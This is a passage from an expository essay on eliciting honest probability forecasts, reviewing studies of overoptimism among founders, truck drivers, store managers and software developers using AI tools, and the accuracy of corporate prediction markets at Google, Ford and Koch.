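His model fits the mayor better than the board, though. The mayor can always check the forecast, because moving the ceremony out of the park doesn't affect whether it rains. But delaying a release may prevent the incident, in which case the board can't check the forecast.

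### Staying with the crowd and standing out from it

Forecasters also want a reputation for being good at forecasting. *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (Carvalho and Larson, 2012) cites a 1983 observation by Friedman that this can distort their reports in two directions. Experts with a reputation to protect tend to stay near the likely consensus, because being wrong is safer when others are wrong too. Those still building a reputation tend to overstate the chance of outcomes they expect the consensus to underrate.

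Stock analysts who still have reputations to build seem to be more cautious. Kubik, Solomon and Hong (1998), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that older analysts issued forecasts earlier than younger ones and departed further from the consensus. Hong and Kubik cite later work by the same team in which young analysts were more likely than older ones to leave the profession after inaccurate or bold forecasts. So a bold forecast may be a good way to build a reputation only for people whose careers can survive a wrong one.

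A contest with a single prize reverses this caution. Suppose the board offers a prize for the best forecast, and the researcher knows her only rival will report 10%. If she honestly reports 20%, she wins only after an incident, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 9%, she wins after a quiet year, which she thinks has an 80% chance. A larger prize increases her temptation to report 9%. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, use a similar example to show why scoring every entry with a proper rule doesn't ensure honest forecasts in a contest.

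Witkowski and colleagues quote the winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. He modelled both the games and what his competitors were likely to submit, then looked for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can strictly reward honesty if the reports and outcomes alone determine the winner. They propose a lottery in which each of n contestants starts with a 1/n chance of winning, and the organiser adjusts that chance by 1/n times the difference between the contestant's score and the average score of the others. Against the rival who reports 10%, the researcher would have a 50.5% chance of winning if she reported 20% and a 49.9% chance if she reported 9%.

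Honesty is now her best choice, but by only a small margin. With 100 contestants, a $10,000 prize gives each the same incentive as a $100 stake in the quadratic rule, which is far too little to offset a manager's displeasure.

### Why the net effect has to be measured

The researcher's shares push her report up, and a manager who wants to launch a product pushes it down. If she could save the money value of the manager's goodwill until the end of the year, the two formulas combine into one:

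r = p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀) − b/(2K)

The table shows the result when a dollar is worth twice as much after an incident and each point costs her $2 in goodwill.

| Stake | Report if she believes 10% | Report if she believes 20% | Report if she believes 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0% | 13% | 37% |
| $750 | 5% | 20% | 44% |
| $1,000 | 8% | 23% | 47% |
| $5,000 | 16% | 31% | 55% |

With a $750 stake, the two distortions happen to cancel if she believes the probability is 20%. If the board raised the stake to $5,000 to make her more honest, her report would rise from 20% to 31%. Hiding her answer from her manager would have a similar effect, because only the insurance motive would remain. Even with the $750 stake, colleagues with other beliefs would still misreport.

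The board can't tell from the formulas where its own staff would fall in this table, because it doesn't know how much a dollar would be worth to them after an incident or how much they think reporting a high number would hurt them. Some staff will also want a delay, and some will want to agree with their colleagues. The board could find out how reports respond by randomly varying the size of the payment and who sees the answers. Paying only half the staff would show the effect of payment, but it wouldn't show whether both halves had shaded their answers to please their managers.

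For founders, both main pressures change direction. A founder becomes rich if her company succeeds, so a payment for forecasting its chance of success is worth more to her if it fails. If she believes that chance is 60% and a dollar is worth half as much to her after success, she gets the most value from the payment by reporting 43%. But if an investor is deciding whether to fund her, she also has a reason to report more than 60%. The investor could therefore receive a modest number from an optimistic founder, or an inflated one from a founder who is privately less confident.

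## Overconfidence and optimism among founders

Founders usually give a high number when an investor asks for their chance of success. A founder may be exaggerating to win funding, or she may sincerely believe the number. She may also be right, since she knows the business better than the investor does. Researchers have tried to separate these possibilities by comparing founders' forecasts with results and, more recently, by paying founders for accuracy.

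### Unpaid odds of success

In 1988, Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg reported a survey of 2,994 new business owners in the United States. About 81% gave their own business at least a seven-in-ten chance of success, and 33% gave it ten out of ten. They were less optimistic about other businesses like theirs. Poorly prepared owners were as optimistic as well-prepared ones.

Even if the other 19% had given themselves no chance, the average answer would have been about 67%. Whether that is too high depends on what the owners meant by success, which probably varied. Yang, Gaulin and Seegert (2022), in *Why is Entrepreneurial Overconfidence (So) Persistent?*, asked about 1,000 business owners in Utah for their long-term goals. About 61% chose profit and growth, 27% wanted enough profit to live on without growing, and 12% had personal or social goals. An owner could consider a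 shop a success if it supported one family for six years and then closed, even though it would count as a failure in a table of business closures.

In a 2010 study, Gavin Cassar compared the specific expectations of Americans who were trying to start businesses with what happened. On average, they overestimated the chance that their efforts would lead to an operating business. Those who got a business running had also expected higher sales and more employees than they achieved. People who had prepared projected financial statements were more over-optimistic about sales. Drawing up projections may focus attention on how the plan could work, though some founders may have written them to persuade a lender.

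### How honest founders can look overconfident

People who overestimate their chances are more likely to become founders. Suppose 100 people think about opening a café, and each has a 40% chance of success. Half of them estimate their chance at 60% and half at 20%, so the group's average estimate is correct. If only those who see a better-than-even chance go ahead, 50 cafés will open. Their owners will expect a 60% chance of success, but only 20 will succeed. Founders as a group would then be too optimistic even if they were no more prone to wishful thinking than anyone else. Each founder has still overestimated their chance, and an investor who relies on their estimates will lose money.

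Selection can also work the other way. If people with unusually good products or contacts are more likely to start firms, founders may be right to rate their odds above those of the average business.

Benoît and Dubra, who later ran the betting experiments in Amsterdam and Munich with Romagnoli, raised a different objection in 2011. They showed that most members of a perfectly rational group can rate themselves above average, a pattern researchers had often taken as evidence of overconfidence.

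For example, suppose 100 founders estimate their chance of finishing in the top half of the group by profit. Early sales have gone fairly well for 80 of them, who each give themselves a 60% chance. The other 20 have had a bad start and give themselves 10%. If everyone is calibrated, 48 of the hopeful founders and two of the discouraged ones will finish in the top half, which is exactly half of the group. So 80% of the founders rightly believe that they are more likely than not to finish in the top half.

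The number of people who think they are above average is therefore poor evidence of overconfidence. A better test compares the group's average probability with the share who succeed, as the later betting experiments did. Both are 50% in this example. Even this comparison needs data from several periods, because a recession can make a whole group of sensible forecasts look too optimistic. Yang and colleagues note that Benoît and Dubra did not extend their objection to overprecision.

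In a 1999 laboratory experiment by Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo, participants chose whether to enter a market that had room for a limited number of winners. The top-ranked entrants shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. If there was room for four winners, nine entrants would break even as a group, and a tenth would cause the group to lose money. Chance determined the ranking in some rounds, and in others it depended on a quiz.

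More people entered when the ranking depended on skill. The difference was larger among participants who had volunteered knowing that skill would matter. They seem to have overlooked that their competitors had volunteered for the same reason. A founder might make this mistake by comparing herself with the general public instead of with others who chose to enter her market. But some participants may have entered the quiz rounds because they enjoy betting on themselves, not because they overestimated their rank.

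### Paying 6,594 firms for accurate forecasts

In *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025) asked owners to forecast a clearly defined figure that the researchers could check. Working with a large US payments company, they collected 18,060 forecasts from 6,594 firms in ten waves between 2019 and 2024. Founders or current chief executives gave about 94% of the answers. The median firm had two employees and took in $72,000 a year.

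In each wave, the owner forecast the revenue her firm would receive through the payments company over the next three months. She won a gift card, worth $25 in the early waves, if her forecast was within 10% of the actual figure. The researchers checked the forecasts against the company's transaction records, so owners could not win by misreporting their sales.

Only 18% of the forecasts were within 10% of actual sales. Owners would have done slightly better by repeating the previous quarter's figure. On average, forecasts were about 16% too high, measured as the gap between forecast and sales divided by the average of the two. An owner who forecast $100,000 and took in $85,000 would be off by that much. The average forecast error was positive in all ten waves, ranging from 4% to 35%, so a single bad quarter can't explain the overestimate.

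Many owners were far from this average, in both directions. Among the 457 firms that gave at least eight forecasts, a tenth had an average error of −37% or lower, and another tenth had an average error of 51% or higher. These lasting differences between firms explained about 30% of the variation in their errors. Owners also tended to repeat their mistakes. An owner whose last forecast had been too high was likely to forecast too high again, even after seeing the actual sales.

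The owners were also overprecise. In the later waves, they gave three or five possible sales figures, from lowest to highest, with a probability for each. These answers implied variances about half the true ones, and 39% of actual results fell outside the whole range the owner had given. The owners had some sense of their own uncertainty, since those who gave wider ranges made larger errors.

In the eighth wave, Bloom and colleagues asked owners how likely they were to win the prize. The average answer was about 63%, more than three times the share who won. The question avoided the vagueness of the 1988 survey by defining success as landing within 10% of a recorded figure. The result also passes Benoît and Dubra's test, because it compares an average probability with a frequency. The owners received no payment for the accuracy of these estimates, so some may have exaggerated. But they had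 little to gain from impressing researchers, and the gap is very large.

These results cover sales over three months, not firms' survival or founders' wealth. Only 10% to 15% of the owners invited to each wave responded. On average, firms received about 60% of their revenue through the payments company, but the optimism was about the same (15%) among firms that received almost all of it that way.

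### What the prize rewarded

The prize for a forecast within 10% isn't a proper scoring rule and doesn't elicit a probability. An owner is most likely to win it by naming the figure with the most probability around it, which may not be the average she expects.

Suppose an owner believes she has a 60% chance of taking in $100,000 and a 40% chance of losing a large client and taking in $50,000. On average she expects $80,000, but she can never win with that forecast. Her best forecast is $100,000, which gives her a 60% chance of winning. If many owners were in the same position, their forecasts would be 27% too high on average by Bloom and colleagues' measure, even if they were all honest and well informed.

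Two findings suggest that this was not the main cause of the optimism. In the owners' stated ranges, the most likely figure was usually close to the average, though owners who had overlooked the risk of losing a client would have given the same answers. The stronger evidence is that larger prizes made forecasts less optimistic. An owner who named $100,000 only because of the rule would have had even more reason to name it when the prize was larger.

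### How larger rewards affected forecasts

In three of the waves, Bloom and colleagues randomly offered a quarter of the owners no prize, a quarter the usual $25, and the other half a prize of between $50 and $400. They were testing whether owners had been careless, or had misreported their beliefs, because accuracy paid too little.

Owners who could win $300 or more spent about 110 seconds on the forecast, while those with no prize spent 50. Without a prize, forecasts in these waves were about 11% too high on average. A prize of $25 to $50 seems to have cut this optimism by more than half, and prizes above $200 almost eliminated it. Bloom and colleagues estimate that a $400 prize reduced it by around three quarters.

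But the forecasts became only slightly more useful. Each extra $100 in prize money raised the share of forecasts within 10% of actual sales by 0.9 percentage points, so a $400 prize raised it from about 16% to 20%. The average squared error did not measurably fall, and the owners' ranges were still as overprecise as before.

Removing the average bias made little difference because it was a small part of the error. In the group with no prize, the average squared error was 0.61, while the square of the average bias was 0.012, so removing the bias entirely would have reduced the squared error by about 2%. The rest came from some owners forecasting far too high, others forecasting far too low, and sales being hard to predict. Larger prizes also lowered forecasts by a similar amount across the whole range of errors, which improved forecasts that were too high but made those that were already too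 low slightly worse.

The effect didn't last. Owners who had been offered a large prize were no less optimistic in the next wave than those who had not.

### Shading, motivated belief or effort

The reward trial shows that payment changed what owners reported, but not why. Owners may have been shading their reports: they privately expected lower sales all along and needed only a small payment to say so. This would explain why a prize of $25 or $50 had such a large effect, and why optimism returned when the prize fell.

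Bloom and colleagues favour a different explanation, *motivated belief*. On this view, an owner holds an optimistic belief because it is useful to her. It may keep her working, for example, or help her inspire employees and investors. She sincerely believes it most of the time but can set it aside when a mistake would be expensive. This would produce the same results as shading.

The two explanations have different consequences for an investor. A founder who is shading makes her own decisions using the lower number, so the investor needs to correct only what she says. A founder with a motivated belief may hire staff and buy equipment based on the higher one. Bloom and colleagues found that firms which had been too optimistic in earlier waves employed significantly more people, both at the time and later. This suggests the owners acted on their optimism, but it doesn't rule out shading, because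 firms that were about to expand may have hired early and forecast high sales.

A third possible explanation is effort. When the prize was larger, owners spent an extra minute on the question and gave fewer round numbers. If they had used that minute to find better information, errors in both directions should have shrunk, which did not happen. But a minute's thought might have been enough for an owner to replace her sales goal with a more cautious figure, so effort could explain some of the drop in optimism.

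The small payments that worked here are unlikely to work in a funding meeting, because no investment depended on these owners' forecasts.

### Data, practice and scenarios

Bloom and colleagues ran three other randomized trials to test whether help improved owners' forecasts. They also asked 53 people, mostly economists and economics students, to predict the results of all four trials. The table shows changes in percentage points.

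| Trial | Change in average optimism | Change in share within 10% | Predicted change in that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking recent sales first | −3.7 | +2.0 | +7.8 |
| $400 reward | −7.6 | +3.5 | +5.7 |
| Practice on invented firms | −0.9 (not significant) | −1.4 (not significant) | +10.9 |
| Considering scenarios first | +2.2 (not significant) | −0.6 (not significant) | +9.3 |

In the trial on recent sales, owners had to open their account page with the payments company and copy out their revenue for the last three months before making a forecast. This step added about 45 seconds to the survey. Unlike larger rewards, it reduced errors in both directions, and it also made the owners' ranges slightly less overprecise. Many owners evidently hadn't looked at the page, even though they could have done so at any time for free.

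Bloom and colleagues estimate that the extra prize money was worth about $300 per hour of checking, or perhaps $500 before tax. They count only 20 of the 45 seconds because, they say, the rest went on other survey tasks. Counting all 45 would give about $133 an hour, still a good return for most small businesses. Yet owners who had to check their sales in one wave were no more accurate in the next. This may be because an owner who already gives herself a 63% chance of winning sees little need to look anything up.

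In the practice trial, owners saw graphs of past revenue for up to ten invented firms, predicted the next quarter for each, and then saw a suggested forecast. The suggestion gave half the weight to the latest quarter and a sixth to each of the three before it. The owners' errors had roughly halved by the end of the exercise, but they forecast their own sales no better than before. This resembles Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's finding that calibration training carries over poorly to other tasks. Owners may also have learned to extrapolate from a graph without expecting their own firm's sales to follow a similar pattern.

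In the scenarios trial, Bloom and colleagues asked for the lowest and highest possible sales before the main forecast instead of after it. The change had no measurable effect. The people predicting the results had expected practice and scenarios to help most, and 47% of ordinary forecasts to fall within 10% of sales. They overestimated, which is a warning to any investor who assumes that a short training session will produce reliable forecasts.

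### Monthly forecasts and reminders of past errors

The Utah study followed business owners for 13 months, starting in March 2021. Each month, Yang and colleagues asked each owner for the firm's recent revenue and a forecast of growth over the next four weeks. The median firm was seven years old and had two employees besides the founder. In the untreated group, the median forecast was too high by 5 percentage points of monthly growth. Among firms at least seven years old, it was still 4 points too high, so experience had not removed the error.

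Yang and colleagues convert the monthly figure into an annual overestimate of almost 80%, but that calculation assumes the errors compound. An owner who starts from her actual sales each month can forecast 5 points too high every time without ever overestimating her annual sales by 80%.

The median error can also make a rational owner look optimistic. Suppose a firm's sales stay flat in nine months out of ten and jump by 50% in the other. An owner who correctly forecasts average growth of 5% will be 5 points too high nine times out of ten, so her median error is 5 points even though her average error is zero. In the first month of the Utah data, the median error across all groups was about 3 points and the average was 1 point, so skewed growth may account for part of the 5-point figure.

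The main analysis also treated the owners' growth goals as their forecasts, though a goal may be deliberately ambitious. Most owners' targets were supposed to match their best guesses, and Yang and colleagues' results on their training programme held among the owners whose targets did.

The owners' 80% ranges were also too narrow. Yang and colleagues report a gap of 21 percentage points between these ranges and the ones that the firms' actual growth would justify. Their formula divides the difference in width by 2.65 to express it as a standard deviation, so if the 21 points come from that formula, the ranges were about 56 points too narrow. But the comparison treats all variation in growth over the year as uncertain, including changes an owner could predict. A toy shop that knows it will be busy in December can reasonably give a narrower range for that month than its sales over the whole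 year would suggest.

Owners may fail to learn from their errors partly because they don't remember them. When Yang and colleagues asked the untreated owners how far off their last forecast had been, the median answer was zero. Owners who recalled smaller errors also tended to be more optimistic.

Yang and colleagues therefore showed another group of owners their actual error every month, but the reminders did not reduce overestimation. They suggest that owners who could no longer forget a mistake blamed it on outside events instead. They counted this blame as wrong when the typical firm in the owner's industry had beaten its forecast. Among reminded owners, those who wrongly blamed outside events made much larger overestimates than those who didn't, but there was no such difference among untreated owners.

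That contrast is weaker evidence than it looks. The reminded owners explained a shortfall the survey had just shown them, while the untreated owners explained one they remembered, perhaps wrongly. This difference could make the link between blame and overestimation stronger in the reminded group even if the reminders did not change how owners thought. And only about 3% of the untreated group's answers counted as wrongly blaming outside events.

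### Whether testing a business idea makes owners more realistic

A third group in Utah received the same reminders and a monthly exercise in thinking like a scientist. Owners wrote down what was unusual about their business, what obstacles it faced, which plans might help, and what would have to be true for those plans to work. A month later, they described any tests they had run. One furniture maker tried advertising, discounts and a cheaper range of products to find out why demand was low.

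Access to this exercise increased the owners' overestimation by 2.3 points but made their ranges about 15% less overprecise. Thinking about what makes a business special may encourage hope, while listing everything that has to go right shows how much is uncertain. The extra optimism was about 5.7 points at the start and faded by roughly half a point a month.

Yang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that testing makes owners more realistic. They measured how much each owner wrote about theory and about tests, and estimated that a typical increase in testing relative to theory reduces overestimation by 2.25 points but makes ranges more overprecise.

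The experiment doesn't support this conclusion, because it randomized access to the whole exercise, not how much owners tested. The estimate divides the effect of access on overestimation by its effect on the amount of testing text minus theory text. Owners with access wrote much more about theory than about tests, so access lowered that difference. Because access also raised overestimation, the estimate is negative, which makes testing look beneficial. Dividing by the increase in theory text instead would give a positive number and make theory look harmful. Both results come from the same finding that access made owners more optimistic.

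Testing may still help. Researchers could find out by giving every owner the theory exercise and randomly choosing which of them go on to test their ideas.

Halfway through their study, Yang and colleagues introduced a $5 bonus for growth forecasts within 5 points of the reported result. All the owners became eligible at the same time, so the study can't show how the payment affected optimism. The owners also reported their own revenue, so an owner whose forecast narrowly missed could have won the bonus by adjusting her sales figure. Bloom and colleagues prevented this in their study by using transaction records.

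### Why optimism can be useful and still cost money

Economists have a standard account of why a motivated belief might survive repeated disappointment. In a 2002 model by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, people put off work even when doing it would benefit them. Someone with this weakness may do better if she overestimates her chance of success, because expecting a larger reward gets her to start. Correcting a founder's overestimate could therefore hurt her business, even if it made her forecast more accurate.

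The Utah owners did think that higher goals would make them work harder. When asked to imagine raising their monthly growth goal by five points purely to motivate themselves, they expected to work a median of five more hours a week.

But the owners may already have been working too much. Yang and colleagues asked what an extra hour of work was worth to each owner, after subtracting the value of her free time. The median was a gain of about $3, which suggests that the typical owner thought her hours were about right. After correcting for overestimation, the median became a loss of $70. The correction relies on strong assumptions, including that owners misjudge profits by the same proportion as sales, so the size of the loss is very uncertain.

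Optimistic owners' long hours could explain why competition doesn't drive them out. The extra work raises the firm's recorded profit, which helps it survive, but the accounts leave out the evenings and family time the owners give up. Consistent with this, Bloom and colleagues found no sign that the larger firms in their sample were less optimistic on average, although those firms' forecasts were more accurate.

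Optimism can also waste capital. Bloom and colleagues simulated firms with their respondents' typical biases and compared them with firms that forecast rationally. The biased firms held about 16% more capital and produced about 5% more, but earned 14% less profit for each unit of capital. The simulation left out any motivating effect of optimism, so it can't show whether founders would be better off without it.

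Investors can get a more realistic number without settling that question. They could pay a founder for a private forecast that they will check against sales records, and she could still be as hopeful as she likes in front of staff. They would have to offer the payment every time, since optimism returned in the next wave of the reward trial. They should also compare the forecast with last quarter's sales, because even the owners with $400 at stake missed by more than 10% about four times out of five.

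## Optimism among employees and managers about their own work

Employees' forecasts are often easier to check than founders', because employers record what each person produces. *Worker overconfidence* (Hoffman and Burks, 2020) used such records to follow 895 new long-haul truck drivers at a large American company for up to two years. The company paid by the mile, so a driver's weekly mileage largely determined his income. Each week, Hoffman and Burks messaged the drivers through their trucks' computers to ask how many paid miles they expected to run in their next pay week.

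New drivers overestimated their weekly mileage by roughly 500 miles, about 25% of the average. The gap narrowed slowly and was still 150 to 200 miles after 100 weeks. The pattern was similar among drivers who stayed for at least 75 weeks, so the departure of the most optimistic drivers doesn't explain why the gap narrowed. Drivers beat their own forecasts in 35% of weeks. The forecasts also contained some information, since a driver who predicted 100 miles more than a colleague drove about 15 miles more.

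These forecasts were unpaid, but the drivers had little reason to distort them, because Hoffman and Burks repeatedly assured them that the company would never see their answers. A bigger weakness is that drivers answered only 28% of the weekly questions. Hoffman and Burks found no sign that more optimistic drivers answered more often, but they couldn't measure the optimism of the 38% who never replied.

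### Paying drivers for accuracy

A driver may have reported a target, or the miles he would run if nothing went wrong, in which case paying for accuracy should have lowered his forecast. Hoffman and Burks tested this on 272 drivers at a second company, randomly offering some up to $10 a week. Under a version of the quadratic rule, a perfect forecast earned $10, a miss of 500 miles earned $7.50, and a miss of 1,000 miles or more earned nothing. A smaller group could later earn up to $50 a week.

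The $10 offer lowered the drivers' average forecast by about 33 miles and the $50 offer lowered it by about 5, but neither change was distinguishable from zero. The drivers overestimated by about 250 miles on average, so payment did not remove all of their optimism. The margins of error allow for a reduction of up to 131 miles from the $10 offer and 181 miles from the $50 offer. These results don't rule out an effect about as large as the one in Bloom and colleagues' trial, where small prizes removed more than half of the firm owners' optimism.

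The $10 offer was also a weak incentive. A driver who always forecast 250 miles too high would have lost only about 63 cents a week on average, before applying the floor at zero. The same error would have cost him $12.50 under the $50 offer, but only 26 drivers were assigned to it.

Information had a clearer effect than money. In an online appendix, Hoffman and Burks describe a message they read to 75 drivers. They told the drivers that new drivers elsewhere had overestimated by around 500 miles a week, asked whether their own recent forecasts had been too high and what might go wrong in the coming week, and reminded them of their average forecast. A comparison group of 73 drivers heard only the reminder. Forecasts fell by 208 miles in the week of the message, about four-fifths of the average overestimate.

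In later weeks, the estimated reduction was between about 60 and 110 miles and no longer distinguishable from zero. A narrower comparison, using only the weeks after the message, still showed a reduction of 171 miles four to six weeks later, so it is unclear how quickly the effect faded. Drivers with money at stake lowered their numbers by about as much as those without, which suggests that many had changed their minds, although some may have just wanted to satisfy the interviewer.

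### Why an employer may prefer optimistic staff

Optimistic drivers were more likely to stay. Among drivers with the same average mileage so far, those who forecast 100 more miles were 6% less likely to quit. This is a correlation, and drivers who already planned to leave might have forecast fewer miles because they expected to slow down. Hoffman and Burks found the same pattern with earlier forecasts, which makes that explanation less likely.

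Drivers who stayed were valuable to the first company because it had paid for their training. Those who left within a year owed it $3,500 to $4,000, but it collected only about 30% of this debt. Hoffman and Burks modeled drivers' decisions to quit and estimated that removing the drivers' overconfidence would make them moderately better off and substantially reduce the company's profits.

That estimate assumes that drivers overestimated this job more than the alternatives. If they were equally optimistic about other work, correcting both beliefs might have little effect on who left. Only 12% of the drivers who answered an exit survey had moved to another long-haul job, so most were comparing trucking with something quite different.

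### Store managers who remembered better results

The drivers' mileage depended partly on weather, traffic and which loads they received, so they could easily dismiss a bad week. *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (Huffman, Raymond and Shvets, 2022) studied 239 store managers at a food and beverage chain, who received more formal feedback. The chain ranked all its managers every quarter and paid bonuses by rank. The typical bonus was about 22% of base salary. Each manager received a table of the full ranking and discussed it with a superior.

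In late 2015, the managers predicted which fifth of that quarter's ranking they would finish in. Those who predicted correctly won about $22, and the researchers promised not to share the managers' answers with the company. About 35% of the managers were right, 47% predicted a better result than they achieved, and 17% predicted a worse one.

This imbalance doesn't prove overconfidence. The prize rewarded managers for naming the fifth they were most likely to finish in, and Benoît and Dubra showed that many well-informed people can reasonably name a high one. Huffman and colleagues therefore compared the predictions with a statistical model based on each manager's results over eight earlier quarters. Of the 77 managers with a long enough record, 48% were more optimistic than the model and 21% were less optimistic. The managers may have had information about their stores that the model lacked,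 but such information should have made experienced managers more accurate. Instead, about 36% of managers with less than two years' experience predicted correctly, compared with 35% of those with more.

Huffman and colleagues suspected that managers weren't learning because they misremembered their results. They asked each manager to recall her rank from the second quarter, which she had learned about two months earlier, and paid $1.50 for an answer within ten places. About 56% remembered a rank too good by more than ten places, and 24% remembered one that was too bad. The average error was more than 30 places in the flattering direction. Managers who had finished near the top remembered accurately, while those in the middle and below made most of the flattering errors.

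Huffman and colleagues found that managers with flattering memories of their past performance were also more likely to make overconfident predictions. Among managers with similar actual results, those who remembered a better rank predicted a better one. This fits the theory of motivated belief, in which people protect a flattering belief by forgetting the evidence against it. But confidence could also influence memory, since a manager who has forgotten her rank and thinks she is good at her job may guess that it was high. The study measured memory and prediction in the same session, so it can't separate these explanations.

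Unlike the optimistic drivers, overconfident managers were no more likely than other managers to stay with their employer. They also performed no worse, though they hired fewer assistant managers.

### Developers who expected AI to save time

A randomized study by METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, found a similar error in software developers' forecasts of how AI tools would affect their speed. In early 2025, 16 experienced developers listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on that task. METR paid them $150 an hour, with no bonus for accurate forecasts.

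The developers expected AI to cut their task time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it, with a margin of error from 2% to 39% longer. After the study, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

The developers could time each task only with AI or only without it, so they had to guess how long it would have taken the other way. A driver who forecast 2,400 miles and drove 2,100 can compare the two numbers directly. The study also covered few people and tools that are now old, so its estimate is weak evidence of how AI affects programming today.

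In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, tasks took about 18% less time with AI for developers returning from the first study and 4% less for new recruits, but both margins of error included zero. METR warned that the results were unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some refused to take part and others withheld the tasks where they expected AI to help most. This probably made AI look less useful than it was. METR also paid less than before, which may have changed who volunteered. If AI tools do now save time, the old forecast of 24% would look much more accurate even if nobody had become better at forecasting.

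### Company prediction markets

The drivers, managers and developers each made forecasts alone, but in a company prediction market, colleagues can bet against an optimist. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied markets at Google, Ford and an anonymous maker of basic materials, which they had named as Koch Industries in an earlier working paper (2013).

Google let all its employees trade, mostly on whether the company would meet its quarterly goals. For a question such as how many people would be using Gmail by the end of June, an expert divided the possible answers into five ranges that seemed equally likely. A trader could exchange one unit of play money for five tickets, one for each range, and sell those she thought overpriced. At the end of the quarter, Google converted the play money into raffle tickets for prizes worth $10,000 in total, or between $25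 and $100 per active trader.

Ford let only staff with relevant expertise trade in its markets, which covered the weekly sales of six models and whether focus groups would like proposed car features. It offered a few $100 gift certificates. Koch invited 58 people, and 57 took part. It rewarded the best traders only with publicity. Most of Koch's questions concerned commodity prices, the economy and politics, so they did not test optimism about employees' own work.

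With so few traders, an employee at Ford or Koch might have waited days for someone to trade with. Both firms therefore used a computer that always offered to buy or sell, raising its price after each purchase and lowering it after each sale. The pricing formula came from the logarithmic scoring rule, and in effect it paid each trader for improving on the previous price. Suppose the price implies a 50% chance, a trader believes 20%, and each unit of score is worth 100 points. If she sells until the price reaches 20%, she gains 47 points if the event doesn't happen and loses 92 if it does. She expects to gain about 19 points, more than she would expect from moving the price to any other level.

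The markets' forecasts were more accurate than those of the firms' own experts. At Ford, the market's average squared error was 25% lower than that of the specialists the company employed to forecast sales. That corresponds to a typical error about 13% smaller, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.104). At Google and Koch, prices from the first day of trading were more accurate than the forecasts implied by the experts' ranges, but those experts were only helping to set up a market and may not have tried as hard as Ford's forecasters.

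Google's traders overpriced outcomes that were good for the company. The working paper reports the same bias in Ford's markets on car features, although the published paper's abstract mentions it only at Google. At Ford, features trading below about 70% were substantially overpriced. Features that divided employees seem never to have won enough support from focus groups.

At Google, people working on a project and their friends made about 10% of the trades in markets on that project, and they tended to be optimistic. They may have believed in their projects, or they may have wanted them to look good because Google displayed the prices on its internal home page. Longer-serving software engineers at headquarters were less optimistic and made more profit. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), an earlier paper on the same markets, found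 that new employees were among the optimists and that the bias was stronger on days when Google's share price was rising.

Google's staff were still willing to bet against management. They bet heavily that the company would fail to hire a senior executive, a goal it had missed for six quarters in a row. At a company meeting, one of the bosses joked that he was outraged by the lack of flattery. He also said the company had changed its plans for the job, and Google filled the post that quarter.

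The biases at Google and in Ford's sales markets had disappeared by the end of the period studied, while the markets on car features closed too early to show a trend. Experienced traders bet against the biases and earned more, which suggests that some people learned. But traders who had done badly also traded less, so prices could become more accurate without the optimists changing their minds.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz chose these firms partly because their markets were among the largest they knew of, and less successful markets may have stayed small or shut down. Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* describes company markets' record as mixed.

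### What employees' shares and options reveal

Employees also bet on their employer's future when they accept shares or stock options (rights to buy shares later at a fixed price) in place of salary. An optimist should give up more salary for them. Suppose a job pays only a bonus, which the worker receives if she succeeds, and she could earn $12 elsewhere. If her real chance of success is 50%, she needs a bonus of $24 to earn as much on average. If she believes her chance is 80%, she will accept a bonus of $15, which is worth only $7.50 on average at her real chance.

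*Contracts for Agents with Biased Beliefs* (Sautmann, 2011) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants took a quiz, guessed their scores, and then played the roles of workers and employers. Overconfident workers accepted contracts with lower expected pay, and employers made them less generous offers. The experiment involved no company, so loyalty to one could not explain these results.

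Outside laboratory experiments, it is harder to tell why employees accept equity. In 2005, Paul Oyer and Scott Schaefer examined three possible reasons why firms grant stock options to middle managers. They rejected the first, that options make people work harder, because a middle manager has little influence on the share price. The grants were consistent with the other two, retaining staff and sorting, in which options attract people already optimistic about the firm. Sorting can fill a company with people who overestimate its prospects even if job-seekers in general do not, as in the earlier café example.

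Nittai Bergman and Dirk Jenter pointed out in 2007 that an employer can't easily profit from this optimism if its shares trade publicly. An employee who thinks a $10 share is worth $15 can buy it for $10, so she has no reason to give up $15 of salary for it. The employer gains only if she prefers what it offers, such as options, to the shares she can buy herself. Bergman and Jenter found that firms granted more options to ordinary staff when employees were likely to be too optimistic about the shares and to prefer options to stock. But they inferred this optimism from circumstances such as high past returns rather than asking employees for their forecasts.

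Retirement savings are more direct evidence, because employees choose how to invest them. Shlomo Benartzi found in 2001 that employees put about 40% of their discretionary contributions into company stock at firms whose shares had done best over the previous ten years, and about 10% at firms whose shares had done worst. The stocks employees favoured did not later do better, so inside knowledge is an unlikely explanation. Employees probably expected past success to continue, but pride in a successful employer could have had the same effect, so an employee's holdings are poor evidence of the probability she would give if asked.

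### How workers differ from founders

Workers and founders differ most clearly in who bears the cost of their optimism. A founder's optimism can lose her investors' money, so the investors have a reason to correct it. A trucking company has the records to correct its drivers' forecasts, but Hoffman and Burks's model suggests that it would lose money by doing so. An employee may also have colleagues who know her work and can bet against her, as at Google, while a founder is often the only person who knows her business in detail.

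The drivers improved slowly with experience. Their overestimate fell from a quarter of their mileage to roughly a tenth over two years, while the store managers did not improve. One possible reason is that drivers saw a new result every week, whereas managers saw one only every three months and had time to forget it in between. But the jobs also differed in many other ways.

The kind of feedback may matter more than the amount. Yang and colleagues' monthly reminders of past errors did not make business owners less optimistic, but a single message about other drivers' errors immediately lowered truckers' forecasts. Owners could blame outside events for their errors. A new driver who is told that most new drivers overestimate their miles has a harder time explaining why he would be an exception.

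## Events that resolve late, destroy the payment or cannot be checked

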